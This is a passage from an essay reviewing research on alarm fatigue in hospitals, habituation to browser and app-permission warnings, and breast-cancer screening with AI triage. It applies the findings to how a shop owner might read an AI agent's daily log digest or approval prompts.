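The 2017 result counts against the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which a burst of useless alarms dulls the response to the next one, but it does not rule out a slower decline in responsiveness. Every nurse in the study worked on a unit where more than 99% of alarms needed no action, so the study had no comparison group with reliable alarms. First-year nurses responded faster than their senior colleagues, who may have become habituated or may have learned which alarms can wait.

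Nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which supports an explanation based on skill, but there were only 50 such alarms. This evidence may also be partly circular, because the 2015 definition counts an alarm as actionable if a nurse intervenes. A nurse who arrives quickly may turn up the oxygen during a dip in the patient's oxygen level that would have passed before a slower colleague arrived. If the 2017 study classified alarms in the same way, prompt responses would have made some of the alarms actionable.

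Still, the nurses were clearly selective. Fernandes and colleagues describe research in which people responded to alarms about as often as they believed alarms were true, so those who thought 10% were true responded to about 10%. Someone who chose that 10% at random would miss nine in ten real emergencies. The Philadelphia nurses did much better than random choice, since they reached lethal-rhythm alarms nine times as fast as other alarms.

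*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) examined how nurses choose which alarms to answer. In a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms, cameras photographed the doorways of ten infants' rooms every five seconds for about 2,400 hours. The infants set off nearly 6,000 critical alarms, all of which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When the nurse was outside the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms.

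It was probably reasonable not to respond to many of the other 74% of alarms. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm 6, whereas nurses who came within 90 seconds took a median of 55, so most alarms had stopped before anyone could have arrived. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The odds were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms than for low-oxygen alarms, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Nurses also responded more readily to infants with acute conditions such as sepsis than to those with chronic lung disease. They could check the infant's readings on a central screen before deciding whether to go, so staying away did not always mean they had ignored the alarm.

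In two other studies of behavior, staff were similarly selective about the alarms they answered. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, observers followed nine nurses, who did not respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. Each additional second of delay was associated with 128 more alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but only about five more for low-severity ones. Frequent alarms seem to have slowed mainly the responses to low-severity alarms, although confirming an alarm does not prove that anyone assessed the patient.

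### Surveys of nurses

Most research on alarm fatigue relies on nurses' own reports rather than observation. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) systematically reviewed seven studies covering 389 nurses, all of which used questionnaires or interviews. Much of the evidence in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies, also comes from nurses' reports of headaches, exhaustion, stress and their own attentiveness.

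Such studies are good evidence that alarms make the job unpleasant, but weaker evidence about missed alarms. Later papers can also state their claims more strongly than the originals did. According to Lewandowska and colleagues, 93% of nurses in one survey thought that alarm fatigue *may* cause people to silence or ignore alarms. Bråberg and colleagues, citing a review by Lewandowska, write that 93% reported that it *led to* silencing or ignoring them, which sounds like an account of what nurses did rather than their opinion about a risk.

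Self-reports are sometimes accurate, though. Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 56 nurses in their unit, and 23% said they went straight to the room after a critical alarm, close to the 26% response rate on camera. Self-reports and video disagree about the effect of having family present. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, while the nurses filmed in Philadelphia took nearly twice as long when family was there. The hospitals may differ, or the Dutch nurses may have misjudged their own behavior.

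### Prescribing alerts and repetition

Doctors also get warnings from electronic patient records, which display reminders about overdue tests and alerts about dangerous drug combinations. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of these records to separate explanations for alert fatigue that alarm studies usually mix together. The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

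Clinicians' acceptance rates were 30% lower for each additional reminder they got per visit, but were no lower among clinicians with more visits a year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every additional five percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. By that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when a quarter are repeats would accept about 13% if 45% were repeats.

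The researchers also looked for habituation over months. They expected acceptance of six new reminders to start high and then fall, but found no such pattern. In an earlier study they cite, however, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So time alone doesn't reliably make people respond less.

The results are clearer for reminders than for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall. The workload measure was also crude, since a yearly total doesn't show how busy a clinician was on a particular afternoon. Lower acceptance doesn't necessarily mean worse care, since a doctor whose patient has already refused a vaccine is right to dismiss the second reminder. But if repeats are mostly useless, a hospital can remove them without first determining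 whether doctors are tired of them.

### Reducing the number of alarms

The best-known reduction in alarms came from a six-week pilot in one heart unit at Boston Medical Center, which Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014. Many of the unit's audible alarms sounded briefly and then reset themselves, so nobody had to look at them. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and made each of these alarms either a crisis alarm, which a nurse had to check, or a silent message. Audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967.

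Hospitals disagree about which alarms to promote. The Boston hospital made one slow ventricular rhythm a crisis alarm so that nurses would see it each time. Drew and colleagues object that guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. Of the 4,361 such alarms in their data, 95% were false and none was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The San Francisco hospital made the alarm silent instead, expecting to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

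Delaying alarms is another remedy, because many readings return to normal on their own. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 94% of oxygen alarms in another unit were the less urgent kind, and that two-thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. Fernandes and colleagues cite a review in which delays reduced false alarms by 25–67%, and programs of all kinds reduced total alarms by 18.5–89%.

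Delaying an alarm can also delay help in an emergency. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting until ventricular tachycardia had lasted 10 seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed 85% of the true alarms for it, nearly all of which needed no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed even more, but the 12 episodes that lasted that long were all cardiac arrests, and help would have come half a minute later. They also point out that an often-cited estimate, that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds cuts oxygen alarms by 70%, came from replaying old recordings and included no data on what happened to patients.

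The purpose of removing alarms is to get nurses to respond better to those that remain, but most of these figures only count alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured responses before and after intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. The share of alarms that nurses investigated and dealt with rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half still got an inadequate response.

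Recent reviews have not closed that gap. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and some wards had switched alarms off. For prescribing alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found it feasible to rank alerts by severity, ask doctors to justify overrides and suppress alerts using machine learning. Showing that these measures are feasible does not show that they improve detection of real problems.

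### From alarms to agent records

An approval prompt is the agent record most like an alarm, because it interrupts a person and calls for a response. Ancker's findings on repetition probably apply to prompts too. If the shop's agent asks every night whether it may read the same folder, the owner will likely give the request less thought, and a standing permission for that folder would remove the repeats. But an unanswered prompt leaves the agent waiting, whereas a monitor keeps running when a nurse ignores its alarm, and the alarm may sound again. The quickest way to get the agent working again is to click "Allow", so fatigue may make the owner respond faster, even though it slows nurses down. Response times are therefore a poor measure of how well people review prompts. Browser warnings are a closer comparison in this respect, because people also have to click them away.

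A digest makes no sound and nobody has to respond to it, so alarm counts and response times are of little use in predicting whether the owner will keep opening it. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, said of ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". The owner might likewise stop reading a digest without ever feeling overwhelmed, and a survey about fatigue would not detect this.

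The way people choose what deserves attention does carry over to the digest. Nurses considered the type of alarm, how long it lasted, the patient's condition and whether earlier alarms had been real. A digest that reports a deletion and a routine comparison in the same tone gives its reader few such cues. A nurse who misjudges an alarm may also get a second chance, because a serious problem tends to persist and keep the alarm sounding. The digest mentions the old export files only once, so a reader who overlooks that line gets no further sign that the invoices are gone.

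The hospital findings apply to warnings that software raises about particular log entries, not to the thousands of entries it leaves unmarked. Anyone who runs such software can follow Bonafide's example and count false warnings separately from true ones that needed no action. Delaying warnings by a minute can prevent some of them, such as when a command fails and the agent corrects it on the next attempt. Delaying a warning about a payment or a deletion would be a mistake, because the action is unlikely to correct itself and may be harder to reverse by the time the warning arrives.

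## Computer security warnings repeated day after day

Browsers and phones interrupt people with security warnings, for example when a website looks unsafe or an app requests access to private data. People see these warnings day after day, usually for no good reason, and have to click them away to continue. This pace resembles that of a daily digest more than a hospital alarm every eight minutes does. Researchers have also been able to study how habituation develops over weeks, a question that the records of prescribing alerts left open.

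### Five days in a brain scanner

Early laboratory studies of habituation to warnings used single sessions. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. A single session can't show whether this activity recovers overnight, so in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a related team, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days, at the same time each day.

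Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty of the warnings never changed, and each appeared four times a day. Another twenty were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed at every showing. One version had a warning symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one zoomed in. The other images were ordinary software screens. Some of these were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

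An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in part of an image. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, with 0.37 more fixations at a warning's first showing of the day than at its last showing the day before. Each repeat within a day reduced the count by about 0.25, so the overnight recovery reversed roughly half of the decline over four showings. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

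People habituated to the polymorphic warnings too, but more slowly. The decline was about a third slower within a day and a fifth slower across days, according to the eye-tracking estimates. Changing the warnings' appearance did not improve overnight recovery. Nobody outside a laboratory sees 160 warnings in half an hour, though, and someone who looks at a warning less may still respond to it correctly.

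### Three weeks of app permissions

The team's second experiment measured what people did. Students used their own Android phones to visit an app store the researchers had built and presented as somebody else's. Every weekday for three weeks, they had to install and rank three apps out of ten. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling the user's browsing data. The researchers told participants not to install any app that requested one of these four, and required them to pass a quiz on the four before starting.

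The 102 participants who took part on at least seven days saw 7,248 warnings, or just under five per weekday each. For 55 of them, the warning always looked the same. For the other 47, its look changed each time, using 16 variations, with a new set of four every four days. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the apps with a risky permission. After three weeks, the group with the fixed warning refused 55% and the group with the changing one refused 76%.

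This decline is hard to explain by rarity, since 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission, or by ignorance, given the quiz results. The list of permissions differed from app to app in both groups, so only the format of the "fixed" warning stayed the same, as in a daily digest that uses one template, and the changing text did not keep people reading.

A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a participant would refuse the next risky app, but the 95% interval runs from no effect to nearly a fivefold increase. Because the analysis covered only risky warnings, it can't show whether people got worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or just became less willing to refuse. Another 32 students dropped out in the first week, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than average.

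### Making the decisive text harder to skip

Another approach is to block approval until people have dealt with the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid online workers to review three games. The third game prompted them to install software, and the dialog named the software's publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

With a plain dialog, 61% of participants installed the software from the misspelt publisher and 63% installed the genuine one, so the warning hardly helped them tell the two apart. When participants had to retype the publisher's name before they could click the install button, the share who installed from the misspelt publisher fell to 32%, while 60% still installed the genuine software.

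The researchers then asked participants who the publisher was. Of the 53 people who had installed the suspicious software through the plain dialog, 44 could not pick out the misspelt name, compared with eight of the 31 who had retyped the name and installed the software. The other 23 had apparently noticed the odd name and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that they had antivirus software.

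A further experiment tested these designs after heavy repetition. Participants spent up to five minutes clicking "Yes" on the same dialog as often as they could, while one line showed an unimportant running count. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of those with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow made no real difference, at 15%. When the dialog made people wait for an animation to finish, swipe across the line or retype it before continuing, between 44% and 74% followed the instruction. A group that saw the plain dialog only 22 times before the change did no better than the first group, so it didn't take long for people to stop reading it.

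Everyone in that experiment saw the dialog many times, so it could not show how much the repetition had reduced their attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw it fewer times. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third when there was more repetition. More repetition caused no decline with the two designs that made people interact with the line itself.

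These designs slow people down. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, and although practice brought that below five, swiping still added three or four seconds to every dialog. Retyping was even slower for people new to it. All of these measurements come from single sittings, so they don't show whether people would still read what they retyped after a month. Retyping a folder's name also wouldn't remind the shop owner what the folder held.

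### Browser warnings in 2013

Laboratory studies in the 2000s had given security researchers a low opinion of warnings, because most participants clicked straight through them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against 25.4 million warnings that users of two browsers, Firefox and Chrome, met in their normal browsing. These were the shares that people clicked through:

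| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake set up to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (certificate warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings in five of the six categories, which contradicts the view that people ignore every warning. Both browsers have changed since then, so the figures are dated.

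The gap between the browsers' certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox users had to click three times to get past theirs and Chrome users once, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the gap. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last click went through with it. More people also got past Chrome's malware warning than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. People seem to decide once and then click as often as they have to. Adding an "Are you sure?" to an approval prompt may therefore achieve little unless it makes the person consider the content.

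Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates came from how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times. The same behavior gives a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one warning of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). Chrome also blocked some important sites outright where Firefox let the user choose, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

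Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), later tested how long Chrome should remember such a decision. They randomly assigned users to six policies, from forgetting when the browser restarted to remembering for three months. Depending on the policy, people heeded between 56% and 70% of the warnings. Some of that difference could again be arithmetic, since a longer memory removes repeat warnings that the user would have dismissed. To see whether remembering locked in mistakes, the researchers also measured the "regret rate", which is how often people who had dismissed a warning heeded it the next time. Chrome then adopted a fixed time limit.

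### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

A certificate warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but far more often the website is misconfigured. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off a false warning for this reason, and they accept that clicking through may be "safe and rational". Malware warnings were almost never false, and people heeded most of them. People would behave in roughly this way if they had learned which warnings to trust.

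The same reasoning applies to the digest. If one line in 5,000 is a real problem and the owner spends 15 seconds checking each line, finding one problem takes about 21 hours. Checking every line that carefully is worthwhile only if a typical problem does more harm to the shop than losing 21 hours of the owner's time. Otherwise, it might still be worth checking just the payments and deletions.

People's own explanations also suggest that habituation is only one of the reasons they ignore warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, taken just as they encountered a real warning. Their reasons for heeding or ignoring it varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, similarly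 found that people's browsing history affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warning. But surveys are a poor way to detect habituation because it is largely unconscious, and someone who clicked from habit may sincerely give a better reason afterwards.

How people respond to controlled changes is more informative. A red background or a weekend off should make someone who has habituated pay more attention to the next warning, but should make no difference to someone who dismisses warnings because they are usually wrong. If the warnings become more accurate but look the same, the person who dismissed them as usually wrong should start heeding them after learning of the improvement, while the habituated person may not notice it.

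Vance and colleagues compared a warning that always looked the same with one whose appearance changed. Refusals to install risky apps fell by 32 points with the fixed warning and 11 with the changing one. Both groups had an equal chance to learn that the warnings were empty, since no one who installed a risky app came to harm. About two-thirds of the decline with the fixed warning therefore seems to have depended on how it looked. This is good evidence of habituation, though a new look may also have made some people suspect that something had changed. The remaining 11 points could be habituation, reasonable learning or boredom with the task.

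A company could test whether its log reviewers stop reading because of habituation or because they judge that reading isn't worth their time. Over several months, it could randomly assign reviewers to logs with a fixed or a changing template, and plant test items at a high rate for some and a low rate for others. It would also have to tell some reviewers promptly what harm each missed item would have caused. If only the template affected how they read, the cause would be habituation. If reviewers responded only to the rate of test items and the information about harm, they would be judging how to use their time, and the company could try to persuade them that the logs are worth reading.

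Deliberate skimming and habit can also occur together. The shop owner may reasonably decide in March that the digest deserves only a glance, and by June be glancing out of habit. If the agent then gets access to a new system and starts making mistakes, the habit persists even though the original reason for it no longer holds.

### A digest in the same template every morning

Four changes to the design of warnings have been measured well enough to consider for a digest:

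| Design change | Result | How long the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the appearance at each showing | 76% of risky apps refused at the end, against 55% | 15 weekdays |
| Make people swipe across or retype the key text | 44–74% noticed a change, against 14% | One sitting of five minutes |
| Highlight the key text in color | 15% noticed a change, against 14% | One sitting of five minutes |
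| Stop repeating a warning that the user has dismissed | 56–70% of warnings heeded, depending on the policy | 28 days, after a three-month run-in |

Changing the appearance has the best evidence for warnings that people see every day, but its benefit shrank during the study, since refusals fell in that group too. Three weeks is also a short test for a digest that someone may read for years. How far the result applies to a digest depends on what counts as one exposure. Participants each saw about 71 warnings in the three weeks. The shop owner would reach that number after more than two months if each digest counts as one exposure, but less than halfway down the first 200-line page if each line does.

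Changing the layout can also slow readers down. In *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, people who answered a simple dialog daily over 22 days got faster at it, but lost much of that gain when the interface changed. An owner who has to hunt for the payments section every morning may well give up on the digest sooner. It is probably better to keep the sections in place and vary the look of the few lines that report potentially damaging actions, although nobody in these studies tested this.

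Forcing people to interact with the text suits single decisions. The owner won't retype 200 lines every morning, but could reasonably have to type the name of a folder before the agent deletes it. The line about the old export files would then appear in an approval prompt instead of the digest, and the owner would see it before the agent deletes the invoices.

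## Breast-cancer screening: readers who did not decline, and the effect of highlighting

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, usually of a woman with no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred leads to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists and radiographers who read them go through dozens in a sitting. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol of an English trial, calls the work "repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging". Reading mammograms is more like reviewing logs than watching radar is, because each image stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Mammography screening provides the best evidence that checking for rare problems doesn't have to get worse as a session goes on.

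### Reversing the second reader's order

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If they became less vigilant along the way, both would be least vigilant for the women at the end of the batch. If one reader worked in reverse order, that reader would see those women first, while still alert. The two readers should then disagree more often and, between them, find more cancers.

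Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this at 46 screening centers with 360 readers and about 1.2 million women. For each batch, software chose at random whether the two readers worked in the same order or in opposite orders. From earlier records, the researchers expected one extra cancer to be detected for every 2,000 women.

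The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% interval for the difference extends only to one extra cancer per 2,500 women, less than the expected gain. Disagreements between readers did not increase either. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centers that prevented this.

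An individual reader's odds of detecting a cancer were nearly identical for the first and the 40th woman in a batch. The share of women whom the reader wanted to recall, however, fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

This looks like a stricter criterion, which would normally mean more misses as well as fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest that readers begin by recalling women with minimal signs of cancer. Few of those women have the disease, so readers can become stricter without missing many more cancers.

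A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to show. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's time stamps to study longer sessions, since many readers had worked through several batches without a break of 20 minutes or more. It also included cancers found within three years of a clear result, which the first analysis could not count. There was no significant decline in detection over 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

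Recalls rose again after a break. The researchers recommend letting readers choose how long to work, because enforced breaks would bring back false alarms.

The English result doesn't rule out a small decline, though. The estimated odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that interval compounds to between a 21% fall and a 3% rise in the odds. A Norwegian study cited there found a 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, which is compatible with the English data. Per 1,000 women, the Norwegian readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls, or 50 fewer false recalls for each additional cancer missed. That study could not rule out other explanations, such as readers setting difficult cases aside for later.

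### The same cancers at two levels of prevalence

Readers whose performance stays steady can still miss many cancers. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, nearly half of missed cancers are visible on earlier images when someone looks at them again. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether rarity causes some of these misses, as it does in laboratory searches.

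Researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each mammogram, and none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

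The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy images in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A stricter criterion in the clinic explains much of this pattern, but perhaps not all. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with the formula given earlier, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 images of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But a false alarm in the laboratory had no consequences for anyone, so the radiologists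 may have flagged doubtful images more freely there.

The English and American results are compatible because the researchers compared different things. The English researchers compared the beginning and end of a session at the same prevalence, whereas Evans and colleagues compared two levels of prevalence. A reader who misses 30% of cancers in both the first ten minutes and the second hour has no vigilance decrement, but may still be missing many cancers because they are rare.

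Rarity could matter even more with a digest, because bad log lines are much rarer than cancers. A screening reader in England who checks mammograms from the required minimum of 5,000 women a year sees about 44 cancers, while the owner sees one bad line in 5,000.

### Marks on the image

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, much as highlighting marks entries in a log, and the radiologist decides whether those areas need further tests. American regulators approved the software in 1998, the public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

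Early tests on selected images had been encouraging. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports one in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases. With the software's marks, they identified 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. These rates give a *d′* of 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them, so the radiologists became more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling who had cancer. The software had marked something in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

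The first large evaluation of the software in everyday use, published in 2007, covered 43 American facilities. At the seven that had adopted it, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity measured as *d′* was again almost unchanged, at 2.15 before and 2.13 after. However, only 156 women at these facilities had cancer after the software arrived, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

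Lehman and colleagues used a larger dataset of 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and the rate of false recalls was about the same. They found slightly more non-invasive cancers with the software, but no more invasive ones.

The extra recalls seen in 2007 had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most marks. They had good reason to, since Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate of the benefit, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer.

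The marks may even have done harm. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the hit rate was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Radiologists may have assumed that unmarked areas were safe. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions when the software had not marked them. They advise caution about their own finding because it comes from a subgroup.

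A randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was more favorable, concluding that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. It compared the software with a second reader, whereas the American evaluations compared readers with and without the software. Marks might therefore partly make up for the lack of a second reader in one screening program and add nothing in another.

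A mark shows a radiologist where to look, but newer software can also suggest a conclusion. People sometimes follow such suggestions against the evidence in front of them, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

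When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Experience reduced the bias but did not prevent it. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. So the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can influence a trained reader, but it doesn't measure how many more cancers a clinic would miss because of an AI system.

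### Scores that decide how many people read

Having two people read every mammogram takes a lot of work for each additional cancer found. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, found another 82, or one for about every 1,200 second readings. If software could identify the women most likely to have cancer, a clinic could reserve the second reading for them.

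The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this on 105,934 women screened in 2021 and 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Half of the women got the standard two readings without AI. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total.

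The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had examined the images. The radiologists were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew later.

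| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false recalls. The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate would not rise by more than 20%, but it did not establish that the rate fell.

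The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, though some of the cancers might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase.

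The scores divided the women into groups with very different rates of cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of about 80,000 participants, reports that radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations they read with a score of 10, one for every 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Cancers in the lowest-scoring group were as rare as bad lines in the shop's digest.

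The researchers showed radiologists the scores to make use of the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to become more willing to recall women in the high-risk group and less willing to recall those in the low-risk group. Radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%. But Lång and colleagues warn that if trials show AI support to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

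The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from moving the second reading, because the radiologists also had risk scores, marks and better software than the older products. It also involved only 16 radiologists, at one reading center, using one AI system. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which different ways of using AI raised detection by only 4–5%. They suggest the software or how it fitted into the work could explain the difference.

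### Marking lines or moving readers

Highlighting changes how a person reads a log, but they still have as many lines to check, plus false marks to dismiss, and they may take less care with the unmarked lines. Triage changes how much reading each item gets, so it can shift effort from low-risk items to those where problems are more common.

In the Swedish trial, when a woman with cancer got a low score, one person still read her mammogram, instead of two. If a company's reviewers read only the log lines that software flags, nobody reads a bad line with a low score. The trial's safety results don't apply to that arrangement.

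With a 200-line digest, a company that followed the Swedish design might have two people read the riskiest 14 lines and one person read the other 186. That would take 214 readings, compared with 400 if two people read every line. The shop owner works alone and probably doesn't read every line. There is no second reading to reserve for the riskiest lines, so a risk score would mostly help the owner decide what to skip. To get the protection that the Swedish women had, the shop would need to put more work into reading the digest.

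The design also depends on how well the software ranks the items. In the earlier Swedish analysis, the 7% of examinations with the highest scores contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. If software ranked agent actions less accurately, more of the bad lines would go to a single reader.

### The conditions behind the English results

English screening readers work under conditions that have little in common with the shop owner's. The trial report by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues lists most of them:

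| | English breast screening | The shop's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Formal training and accreditation | None |
| Practice | At least 5,000 cases a year | Whatever the owner reads |
| Second opinion | Two readers, with others to settle disagreements | None |
| Known outcomes | Tests after a recall, and reports of cancers found later | Complaints or losses, if anyone connects them to the agent |
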